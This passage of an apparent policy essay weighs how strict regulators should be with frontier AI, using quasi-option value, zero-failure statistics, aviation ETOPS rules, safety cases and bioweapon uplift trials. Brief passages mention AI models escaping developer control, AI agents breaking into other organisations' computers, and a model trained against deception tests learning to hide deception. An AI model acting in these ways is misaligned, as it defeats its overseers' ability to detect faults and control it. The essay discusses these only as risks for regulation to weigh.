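Maxmin favours the familiar option only if people understand that option better. Ellsberg acknowledged that his rule would often favour current practice over innovation, and warned that confidence about familiar activities may be "self-deceptive". Trans fats and coal smoke are examples of such misplaced confidence. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff's 1977 estimates, coal was 42 times as deadly as nuclear power on the middle figures and about 70 times as deadly on the upper limits. On those figures, ambiguity strengthened the case for nuclear power, the newer technology. A critic of nuclear power could reply that the staff's range for reactors was too narrow.

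The verdict can therefore change with small changes in what people know about the old option. Suppose again that approving a new product would cause between 1 and 19 deaths per 100,000 people. If refusing it leaves in use an old product that causes between 4 and 16, maxmin favours refusal. If the old product's range is 0 to 20, maxmin favours approval, and if it is 1 to 19, the two options tie. All of these ranges have a midpoint of 10, and the verdict depends only on their upper ends.

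A precautionary rule applied to each option separately fails more often. Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that a strong rule against creating risks forbids strict regulation, inaction and everything in between, because all of them create some risk. He thinks people find such a rule useful only because they overlook some dangers, especially familiar ones. Truman Bewley's theory, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein set aside, avoids this deadlock by keeping the status quo unless another option is better under every probability in the set. That would often protect the old product simply because it was there first, which is what critics of new-risk bias object to.

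Whether ambiguity aversion is rational matters less for AI than one might expect. Suppose a regulator is 99 per cent confident that a system's yearly chance of causing extinction is one in a billion, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is one in 100. The average is about one in 10,000, which is 10,000 times Stuart Russell's more lenient limit of one in 100 million, so the system fails his test even without maxmin. Maxmin would raise the figure to one in 100, but it would also raise her estimate of the dangers of delay if she thought that some of those were equally uncertain and equally severe. Her main task is to decide whether the evidence supports even a 1 per cent chance of the worse figure, and she cannot settle that with any of these rules.

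## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

A regulator who doesn't know how dangerous a new system is may be able to find out before deciding. If she can reverse a refusal next year but can't undo the effects of an approval, she may do better to wait, even if she expects the system to do more good than harm. This argument doesn't assume that she dislikes unknown probabilities. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open *quasi-option value*. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

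### What irreversibility means

The original model concerns a tract of land, which its owner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Developed land stays developed. At first the owner can only guess what each use will be worth in the second period, but she will know when that period begins. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares her two choices roughly as follows, where B₁ and B₂ are the net benefits in each period and E is the expected value:

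V(preserve) = B₁(preserve) + E[max{B₂(preserve), B₂(develop)}]

V(develop) = B₁(develop) + E[B₂(develop)]

If she preserves the land, she can choose the better use once she knows what each is worth. If she develops it, she has to accept whatever development turns out to yield. A cruder analysis would work out the expected value of each future use and assume that she picks the larger one now. Quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes:

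E[max{B₂(preserve), B₂(develop)}] − max{E[B₂(preserve)], E[B₂(develop)]}

This is never negative, because an owner who learns more can always stick to her original plan. It is zero if no news could change her mind. As Fisher points out, postponing the decision has value only because the owner learns while she waits.

In this model, a decision is irreversible if it removes later choices, even if the loss is small. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that the word is poorly defined, since time runs one way and any loss is in a sense irreversible. If a patient dies while a regulator delays a drug, the death is permanent. In the model it is a harm of waiting, but the delay is not irreversible because the regulator can still approve the drug next year. Human extinction is permanent and also ends all later choices.

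### A two-period example

Suppose that deploying a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but has a 10 per cent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 150. Deploying it now has an expected value of 20 − 15 = 5, so it passes a simple cost-benefit test. If the regulator waits one period, learns whether the technology is safe, and deploys it only if it is, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 4 more than deploying now.

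Without new information, deploying in the second period would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the regulator would refuse, and waiting would be worth 0. Learning raises the value of waiting to 9, so the quasi-option value is 9. By waiting, the regulator gives up the 5 she could have had by deploying at once.

Deploying at once is better than waiting if the chance of disaster is below about 7.1 per cent, and above 13.3 per cent deployment fails even the simple test. The prospect of learning therefore changes the decision only between those two figures. The higher figure is nearly twice the lower, and the ratio is larger for a technology with a longer life, because a short delay then forgoes a smaller share of the benefits. If the technology yields 10 in each of ten periods and the possible loss is 1,500, a risk of up to 6.7 per cent passes the simple test, but a regulator who could learn the truth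 in one period should deploy immediately only if the risk is below 0.7 per cent.

The regulator also has to learn enough during the delay to justify it. Suppose research would identify only half of all dangerous technologies, with no false alarms. In the two-period example, waiting would then be worth 9 − 7 = 2, less than the 5 from deploying now. Research would have to identify more than about 71 per cent of dangerous technologies for waiting to be the better choice.

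### When information comes only from use

The example so far assumes that the regulator learns by waiting. If she can learn only from use, waiting is worth 0 and deployment is worth 5. A small trial may do better than either. Suppose she deploys the technology at one tenth of its full scale in the first period and learns the truth from this trial, which yields a benefit of 1. If the harm shrinks in proportion to the scale, the expected loss is 1.5 and the total value is 1 − 1.5 + 9 = 8.5. If even a small trial can cause the whole loss, and she bans the technology after a disaster, the total value is 1 − 15 + 9 = −5.

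| How the regulator learns | Loss a small trial could cause | Deploy now | Wait | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By waiting or by use | A tenth | 5 | 9 | 8.5 |
| By waiting or by use | All of it | 5 | 9 | −5 |
| Only by use | A tenth | 5 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Only by use | All of it | 5 | 0 | −5 |

When she learns only from use, the trial is better than full deployment if it risks less than a third of the full loss. If harm shrinks in proportion to scale, she should choose the smallest informative trial, because a larger one adds more expected harm than benefit.

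In the last row, deployment is the better choice only because its expected benefits in this example exceed its expected harm. If the possible loss were 250, deploying would be worth −5 and the regulator should refuse permanently. Quasi-option value plays no role in either decision. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier points out that the case for delay can disappear if only an irreversible commitment produces information, and gives the example of releasing genetically modified organisms.

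Reversible harm strengthens the case for use. Suppose a dangerous technology does 75 of damage in each period of use, instead of 150 at once, and the regulator can stop it after the first. Using it in both periods, whatever she learns, is still worth 5. But if she deploys it, learns whether it is dangerous and withdraws it if it is, the value is 10 − 7.5 + 9 = 11.5. This is better than waiting, even if she could have learned the truth without deploying it.

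### When the prospect of learning reduces caution

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) showed in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* that expecting to learn more doesn't always justify more caution now, though Arrow and Fisher's result might suggest that it does. They compared two societies that consume a possibly toxic product over two periods, where the damage depends on each society's total consumption. Both face the same risk, but one expects scientists to learn more about it before the second period.

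That society can adjust its later consumption to the evidence, so it expects to be better off and has less reason to hold back today. But its later consumption will also vary more with what scientists find, and this added uncertainty is a reason to be careful now. For small risks, and for risks with only two possible levels of damage, the second effect is stronger only if *prudence*, a measure of how strongly uncertainty about the future makes people save, is more than twice risk aversion.

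For people with constant relative risk aversion γ and consumption *x*, risk aversion is γ/*x* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*x*. The condition therefore holds only if γ is below 1. Someone with a γ of 1 would be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubled or halved her consumption. People with a higher γ would refuse the toss. They are more cautious in this sense, but they should consume *more* of the suspect product if they expect to learn about it. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100.

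They then added irreversibility by assuming that people cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. In one simulation with a γ of 0.5, better information cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without this constraint and to less than 2 with it. With a γ of 2, the two effects worked against each other, and better information could raise or lower consumption.

This limit on the argument for waiting matters most where society can offset extra exposure today by cutting back later, as with carbon emissions. Arrow and Fisher's result still holds for an all-or-nothing decision that nobody can reverse. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that irreversibility favours flexibility in more cases than economists had generally recognised, though it can fail to when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. Gollier and colleagues' condition also concerns only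 how the prospect of learning changes the best decision. A society that doesn't meet it may still have good reasons to consume very little of the product.

### Precautions that are hard to undo

Strict regulation can be irreversible too. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes a government that expects to learn more about a pollutant. The government may want lower emissions now in case the damage is permanent, but also less investment in pollution controls in case they turn out to be useless. If an electricity company builds a scrubber and scientists then find that the pollution is harmless, the company cannot get its money back. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) reports Kolstad's finding that faster learning reduces early emissions if controls involve no sunk cost, but has an ambiguous effect if they do.

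Sunk costs can matter a lot. In Pindyck's simplest model, a government can permanently eliminate emissions at a cost it can't recover, while estimates of the damage keep changing. With a discount rate of 4 per cent and damage estimates that have no trend but a yearly volatility of 20 per cent, his formula implies that the government should wait until the expected benefit of acting is twice the cost. At 40 per cent volatility, the benefit should be about 3.7 times the cost. More uncertainty therefore delays regulation in this model. But Saphores and Carr find that enough uncertainty about the pollution itself justifies cutting emissions immediately. So expert uncertainty alone doesn't show which kind of irreversibility should dominate.

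A cautious rule on a new technology may itself be hard to reverse. The Delaney clause has lasted since 1958, although scientists now interpret rat tumours differently. Suppose that in the two-period example a temporary refusal has some chance of becoming permanent, whatever the evidence later shows. Waiting is then worth 9 times the chance that the regulator can still approve the technology, and it is better than deploying only if the chance of a permanent refusal is below 44 per cent. A rule with an expiry date reduces this danger. Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* similarly suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it may increase flexibility.

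Failing to regulate can also become permanent. Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, argues that American agencies put off regulating new technologies because they lack the evidence that courts and cost-benefit rules require. By the time they have it, the industry is large enough to block regulation. He proposes *experimental regulation*, in which an agency temporarily bans or limits a risky technology except in experiments that it organises. For instance, an agency could test whether e-cigarettes help smokers quit. When the experiments end, the agency must either start making a permanent rule or lift the ban.

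This would correct a fault in ordinary screening, which can keep a product off the market without producing any information about it. But Wansley excludes some hazards from his method, because he thinks randomised experiments may be neither feasible nor ethical for catastrophic risks, and that a temporary ban makes little sense if the harm takes decades to appear.

### Which case frontier AI resembles

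The answer depends partly on how a developer releases a model. If it publishes the *weights*, the numbers needed to run the model, other people can keep copies that nobody can recall. That resembles developing the land in Arrow and Fisher's model. If the developer hosts the model on its own computers, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model later. Hosting the model first therefore lets the developer learn from its use before deciding whether to publish the weights. It will not learn everything this way, because outsiders with the weights can remove safeguards that they could not remove from a hosted model.

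Withdrawing a hosted model stops further use but does not undo what people have already done with it. Someone who has used it to design a pathogen keeps the design. Withdrawal is therefore most useful when the harm builds up slowly and people notice it early. If a dangerous model copies itself to computers outside the developer's control, the developer can no longer withdraw it.

Some knowledge does come only from use. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that learning about harms from real-world use generally favours adopting AI faster, especially if regulators can reverse the decision. His examples, given in Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, include misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. Laboratory tests cannot easily show how millions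 of pupils will use a chatbot. These harms mostly grow with use, so a limited release resembles the trial worth 8.5.

Limiting a model to 1,000 customers does not limit the damage from the catastrophes that motivate a strict AI tolerance, such as one customer starting an epidemic with the model's help or the model escaping its developer's control. Such a trial may carry most of the risk of full deployment, as in the version worth −5. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which concerns companies adopting AI, cites Adner and Levinthal's warning that a staged decision is a genuine option only if the possible loss is bounded and the decision-maker can still make a meaningful choice later. A small release may not bound the loss from the worst AI risks.

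But developers can also learn about a dangerous model without releasing it. They can test it in isolation, study weaker models, and work on methods for controlling both. A delay gives them time to do this, so it can produce information. Whether it produces enough depends on how well isolated tests predict behaviour in the world, and on whether findings from weaker models apply to stronger ones. If tests are no better than the research that exposes half of all dangerous technologies, delay may not be worthwhile.

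*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing early for safety research with pausing later, when stronger models may make the research more productive. Early findings protect more of the development that follows, but they may lose their value as models change. In the paper's main scenario, where research is equally productive at any time and its findings stay useful, pausing early is best. Pausing later is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and early findings would have gone out of date.

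Several economists favour something between a halt and full speed. Restraint now keeps open the option of stopping later. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the risks over time. In their model, if the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models learning both by use and by waiting, and recommends limits that regulators adjust as they learn.

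The same paper judges in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI was premature, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. What people learned is relevant, since it shows that using the models produced information. The absence of harm is a weaker reason, because a good outcome can follow from the worse decision. In the two-period example, deploying immediately turns out well nine times in ten, yet waiting is still the better decision if it reveals the truth.

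A government that orders a delay must also be able to keep the choice open. If it stops its own companies but foreign developers publish equally dangerous weights, it gives up benefits without avoiding the irreversible step. It may still learn something useful for its defences, but the delay is worth less than 9.

For premise 2 of the consistency objection, this means that novelty can justify extra strictness when people expect to learn soon and cannot undo a mistake. Both conditions may apply to an AI model whose developer plans to publish its weights, but neither applies to a cleaner coal boiler whose emissions engineers already understand. Quasi-option value supports delay only while useful information is still arriving. Once the regulator in the two-period example has learned all she can, she should deploy the technology if the remaining chance of disaster is below 6.7 per cent. A limit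 as low as one in 100 million would be justified only if the possible loss were much larger than in the example.

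## What a short operating record can show

A limit such as one in 100 million a year sets how much risk is acceptable, but a regulator also needs evidence that a system meets it. The simplest evidence is a period of use in which nothing went wrong.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

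(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, citing the statistician Hanley's 1983 paper "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" A surgeon who has tried a new operation on 30 patients without a death can be confident only that the operation kills fewer than about one in ten patients.

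Showing that a system fails less than once in a million years takes about three million system-years without a failure. A thousand identical systems would have to run for 3,000 years. Showing that a system meets Stuart Russell's more lenient limit for human extinction, one in 100 million a year, would take 300 million system-years. The method is also unsound for extinction, because nobody would be alive to read a record that contained a failure.

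A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If Chernobyl is the only very severe accident in 20,000 reactor-years, the yearly risk per reactor could be as high as one in 4,200. This calculation assumes that a Soviet reactor without a proper containment building is comparable to a modern American one, an assumption few engineers would accept.

The bound is also a cautious upper limit, not a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. Viscusi made a similar complaint about regulators. They recommend using everything known about the risk. If a new pump differs from an old one only in its paint, the old pump's record is good evidence about the new one. But Winkler, Smith and Fryback also point out that different ways of representing ignorance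 can give conflicting advice, and ignorance is usual with a new technology.

### The same tolerance with different evidence

According to Premise 2, extra strictness towards new hazards is a mistake. A regulator can be stricter by tolerating less risk, or by tolerating the same risk and asking for more evidence.

Suppose a regulator accepts one failure per 10,000 machine-years from any machine. An old model has run for 60,000 machine-years without failing, so the upper bound on its failure rate is one per 20,000 machine-years, and it passes. A new model has run for 300 machine-years without failing, so its upper bound is one per 100. She restricts the new model even though she applies the same tolerance to both, has no reason to think the new one is worse, and may well be restricting the safer one.

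This defence works only if somebody would have noticed a failure during the old product's years of use. Americans ate partially hydrogenated oils for most of a century before researchers noticed the harm, so those years were not failure-free.

This kind of strictness should also ease as evidence arrives. Suppose the tolerance is one death per 1,000 machine-years, a failure kills everyone near the machine, and the regulator uses the upper bound.

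| Failure-free machine-years | Upper bound on yearly failure rate | People each machine may put at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

The permission widens a hundredfold while the tolerance stays the same. If one machine had failed during the first 30,000 machine-years, the limit at that point would have been six people instead of ten. The same defence is not available for a rule that stays equally strict whatever the record shows, as the Delaney clause did for food additives.

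### Twin-engine airliners over water

According to MiGFlug's *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, for example, US rules from 1953 required twin-engine airliners to stay within an hour's flight of an airport, so that a plane that lost one engine could land before it lost the other. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) describes the later changes.

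| Year | Maximum minutes from an airport | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 120 | A new generation of more reliable engines |
| 1988 | 180 | The safety record of flights since 1985 |
| 2000 | 207 | The airlines' request for 15 per cent more |

According to MiGFlug, the Boeing 777 received the first 330-minute approval in December 2011. Airlines still have to qualify for these limits, and those that don't must follow the basic 60-minute rule.

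Under the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the usual route to approval requires the specific combination of aircraft and engine to have accumulated 250,000 engine-hours of service. In-flight engine shutdowns must not have exceeded 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for approval up to 120 minutes, 0.02 for 180 minutes and 0.01 beyond that.

The required rate falls as the permitted distance grows because the FAA wanted the overall risk to stay the same. Its 2003 proposal measured that risk with an index:

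route length × average distance to an airport × (engine failure rate)²

The rate is squared because both engines have to fail. A route of 5,500 nautical miles, an average distance of 800 and a rate of 0.02 give an index of 1,760. If the rate halves, the average distance can rise to 3,200 without changing the index.

The FAA used a quarter of a million engine-hours to measure the rate of single shutdowns, which are common enough to appear in a record that short and which a plane can survive on its other engine. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, the record would contain about five. On a ten-hour flight, the chance that either engine fails is then about one in 2,500, and the chance that the other fails during a three-hour diversion is about one in 17,000. Multiplying these gives a chance of about one in 40 million that both fail. Showing this directly with the rule of three would take some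 125 million flights without a double failure.

The multiplication is valid only if the engines fail independently. The FAA saw a bigger threat in common causes, such as the volcanic ash that severely damaged every engine of a Boeing 747 over Alaska. An Eastern Airlines jet nearly lost all its engines because of one maintenance mistake. Counting single-engine shutdowns reveals little about how often one cause affects several engines at once.

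Between 1985 and 1989, the FAA had no numerical standard for engine reliability. As flying hours built up, it made manufacturers find and correct the cause of each problem. Some of the later safety record therefore came from fixing earlier failures.

Tests can replace part of an operating record. Boeing wanted permission for the 777 to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport as soon as it was delivered, but European regulators held their airlines to 120 minutes for the first year, as Smithsonian Magazine describes. A manufacturer can now qualify a new aircraft through design analysis, engine tests and test flights that include the longest diversions, or combine 15,000 engine-hours of service with most of those tests.

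### Testing for very rare failures

Software is harder to validate than engines because engines wear out in predictable ways, while software fails when an unusual combination of inputs exposes a design fault. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could show that a complex program meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

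They considered a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, judged by an observer with no other information. Its chance of running for at least another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The observer should therefore give even odds that the system will last as long again. For even odds of another billion hours, she would have to watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Strong prior confidence would shorten the test, but she would then have to justify that confidence. If she wants even odds of a million hours and can test for only a thousand, she must have believed almost from the start that the system would last a million.

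Debugging helps less and less because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. In one command and control system, engineers increased the total testing time nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

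A developer might instead point to its earlier products. If a method has worked all *n* times it was used, an observer who began with no information should put the chance that it works next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in 12. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs.

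Aviation authorities dealt with the problem by setting no probability for software errors in their guidance for flight software and relying on good engineering practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought such practice fell far short of what the limit required. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they found the basic problem unchanged. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to worry about whether the simulation was accurate. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having proposed a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, saying that the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

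This gives the consistency objection some support. A regulator who refused every AI model whose developer could not show that the probability of catastrophe was tiny would demand more proof than aviation authorities demanded of flight software. The reply is that aviation authorities can ground a fleet after the first crash and correct the fault, whereas the worst harms people fear from AI are too severe to learn from in this way.

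### Losses that a short record is unlikely to contain

A clean record is least informative when a hazard has a *fat tail*, which means extreme losses are likely enough to make up most of the expected loss. Suppose a technology can cause three kinds of accident.

| Deaths in the accident | Yearly probability | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |

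The true expected toll is 111 deaths a year, and the two larger kinds of accident account for 99 per cent of it. There is a 72 per cent chance that neither kind will happen in 30 years, in which case the toll estimated from the record will be about one death a year.

Scarce data also make the tail of the estimated loss distribution fatter. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed that this happens when people do not know the parameters of the process that generates the losses. Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution, in which the probability of a loss falls quickly with its size. If analysts know that the average loss is 1, the chance that the next one exceeds 20 is about one in 485 million. If they know only that ten past losses averaged 1, a standard Bayesian calculation gives (10/30)¹⁰, or about one in 59,000. With 100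 past losses averaging 1, it gives about one in 83 million. More data lower the estimate, but for a large enough loss it always stays far above the figure for a known average.

Weitzman combined this with the assumption that each further fall in consumption does more harm, and that the harm has no limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman (2011) described how probability falls and damage rises further into the tail. If damage rises faster than probability falls, the expected loss is infinite. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis then breaks down, because any price seems worth paying to reduce the danger. He called this the *dismal theorem*. *Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011) quotes his summary that such exposure "can never be fully learned away".

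In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), the economist William Nordhaus agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal, but concluded that the theorem's conditions are too restrictive to cover a wide range of cases. The theorem requires both a sufficiently fat tail and an extreme aversion to the worst outcomes. Such an aversion is hard to reconcile with ordinary behavior, since people accept a small risk of death for a modest benefit every time they drive to a restaurant.

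The theorem is also weak because it leaves out the cost of prevention. If a policy to avert one catastrophe could cause another with an equally fat tail, the expected losses with and without the policy are both infinite, and the theorem cannot rank them. Weitzman told his critics that he cared far more about the simple ideas behind the theorem than about its technical form. Dethier thinks Weitzman and Nordhaus disagreed less about the evidence than about which possibilities a government should consider at all.

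The theorem's lesson for AI is that the estimate of expected loss depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail, and a few years without a disaster reveal almost nothing about that shape. The theorem does not justify refusing every risk. If the worst outcome is the death of everyone alive, the loss is enormous but finite, so the expected loss is finite too.

### Whether a safety record transfers between AI models

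A frontier model does not stay at the frontier for long. The lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI benchmarks, changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks.

If people use a model at a steady rate, seven weeks without a catastrophe rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only catastrophes that would happen more than three times every seven weeks on average. Counting conversations instead gives the same result. If people have a billion conversations with the model in those seven weeks, the bound is three catastrophes per billion conversations, which is still three every seven weeks. A model's record keeps growing if people still use it after a more capable one is released, but by then the regulator has the newer model to consider.

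Pooling the models would give a longer record. If the 17 new leaders count as 17 successes of one method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula still gives a one in 19 chance that the next will fail. This shows how little 17 successes can establish on their own, but it is not a forecast, because the formula assumes no prior knowledge.

Later models are also more capable, which is the difference that matters most. A model too weak to help design a pathogen will have a clean record even if it never refuses such requests, so its record is poor evidence about a stronger successor. Records probably transfer better for more ordinary failures, such as bad medical advice, because earlier models were already capable of them and developers can give the new model the same tests. In a similar compromise, the FAA may count experience on another aircraft towards the 250,000 engine-hours, but a significant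 portion must come from the aircraft under review.

Small failures could provide evidence about the risk of larger ones in AI, as single engine shutdowns do in aviation. Several happened in 2026, including cases where AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. But an aircraft's two engines are partly independent safeguards, while every copy of a model has the same weights. If one copy has a dangerous flaw, so do the others, and a second copy that checks the first may miss the same problems.

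*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not notice a flat spare until she needs it. The essay argues that training a model to pass tests for deception can teach it to hide deception, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. If so, a clean record could mean that the model is safe or that it has learned what its developers look for.

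### Safety cases and risk models

A developer without an adequate record can instead offer a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one that aims to show that the chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million a year. The developer argues that the model could not cause such an event and supports this with tests of dangerous capabilities, outside attempts to misuse the model, and expert judgement about where the danger begins.

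The sketch also limits how far the argument extends. It includes a margin for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and build tools around it, and for further training that uses over 10 per cent of the original training's computing power. Beyond those margins, the developer must prepare a new case. This is a practical way to decide when two models are alike, though the size of the margins is a judgement.

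The rule of three implies that a clean record would have to span 30 million years to support that objective, so nearly all the support must come from the argument. If the yearly risk would be one in 1,000 should the argument be wrong, then the chance that it is wrong must be below one in 10,000 to meet the objective. Littlewood and Strigini's formula implies that someone who trusted safety cases only because of their past success would want to see about 10,000 of them proved right first.

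Critics such as the engineer Nancy Leveson have said that safety cases give false assurance because they are very hard to write and review well. Buhl and colleagues report this criticism and acknowledge that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. They also say that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more capable models. Once a model is able to cause harm, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability, and has to show instead that the safeguards will hold or that the model will not use its abilities to cause harm.

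*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) objects that safety cases do not aim to estimate how likely and how severe a harm is. It calls for developers to build *risk models*, which trace each path from a hazard to a harm and estimate the probability and damage at every step. Test scores would be inputs to these estimates. Independent experts would check the models, and regulators could compare the results with a tolerance set in advance.

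Like counting engine shutdowns, breaking a disaster into steps works because each step is common enough to study. Both methods can underestimate the risk when a single cause can produce several of the events at once. If a catastrophe needs five independent steps, each with a one in ten chance, its probability is one in 100,000. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that a single cause makes all five happen, the probability rises to about one in 100. Touzet and colleagues warn that published work on measuring AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

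They would like future systems to come with mathematical guarantees against the worst outcomes. Littlewood and Strigini saw a difficulty with this too, because a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. They preferred designs in which no single program has to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidance at the time did not let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so engineers had to rely on separate protection as well. An AI developer could likewise restrict a model's access and add protections that work even if the model misbehaves, though this is harder when millions of people use the model for many purposes.

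If none of this evidence is good enough, a strict AI tolerance amounts to a ban until better evidence exists. A regulator could arrive at that ban by applying the same tolerance it uses for older technologies, so the ban need not reflect new-risk bias. Littlewood and Strigini describe the alternative of setting a less strict requirement for a system's early years and defending it openly as a decision about acceptable risk, without overstating the evidence. People can make that decision only if developers publish estimates of how much risk remains after their precautions, and the MIRI essay says its author knew of no major AI laboratory that had published one.

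## Whether frontier AI is a new source of old hazards or a new class of hazard

Premise 3, that a strict AI tolerance reflects new-risk bias, can be true only if the dangers of frontier AI are comparable with dangers that society already tolerates. Some are, such as fraud, but the debate about catastrophe centres on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act outside their instructions. These have familiar counterparts too, but AI might make the worst outcome more severe as well as more likely. It also matters whether AI adds to an old danger or replaces something riskier, because Huber's case for leniency assumed that new products mostly replace old ones.

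### Biological and chemical weapons

In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with sarin on the Tokyo underground, after its attempts at biological attacks had failed. AI adds to this kind of danger without replacing anything riskier, since a terrorist who consults a chatbot instead of a textbook is no less dangerous. AI may also help scientists develop vaccines, a benefit to weigh against the added risk.

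The best evidence of how much AI adds comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models from mid-2025, without the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Participants received no protocol and were trained only in safety and how to use AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

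With so few successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect in either direction. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Other results favoured AI. In cell culture, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

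How much risk such a multiplier adds depends on the risk without AI. Suppose novices have a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing an epidemic that kills a million people, which comes to 100 expected deaths a year. If AI multiplies that chance by 1.42, it adds 42 expected deaths a year, and at the top of the range it adds 162. The trial could not measure how many more people might attempt an attack because they expected AI to help them.

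The result is also weak evidence about newer models or skilled users. Developers have released much more capable models since mid-2025. Anthropic said in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Anthropic distinguishes old hazards from new ones by setting one threshold for help with non-novel chemical and biological weapons and another for help with novel ones. It judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. A model that helps with a known weapon lets more people do what a few can already do, so it is a new source of an old hazard. A model that helps design a worse weapon than any now available increases the harm possible in the worst case. But a weapon can be novel without being worse. Smallpox, an ancient disease, killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth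 century, while a new nerve agent might kill no more people than sarin.

### Cyberattacks

Criminals and governments were using automated hacking tools long before language models existed. In 2024 this was a good reason to think that AI added little to the danger. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) concluded that models anyone can download added little to the danger from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI to find and fix the same flaws. The conclusion assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

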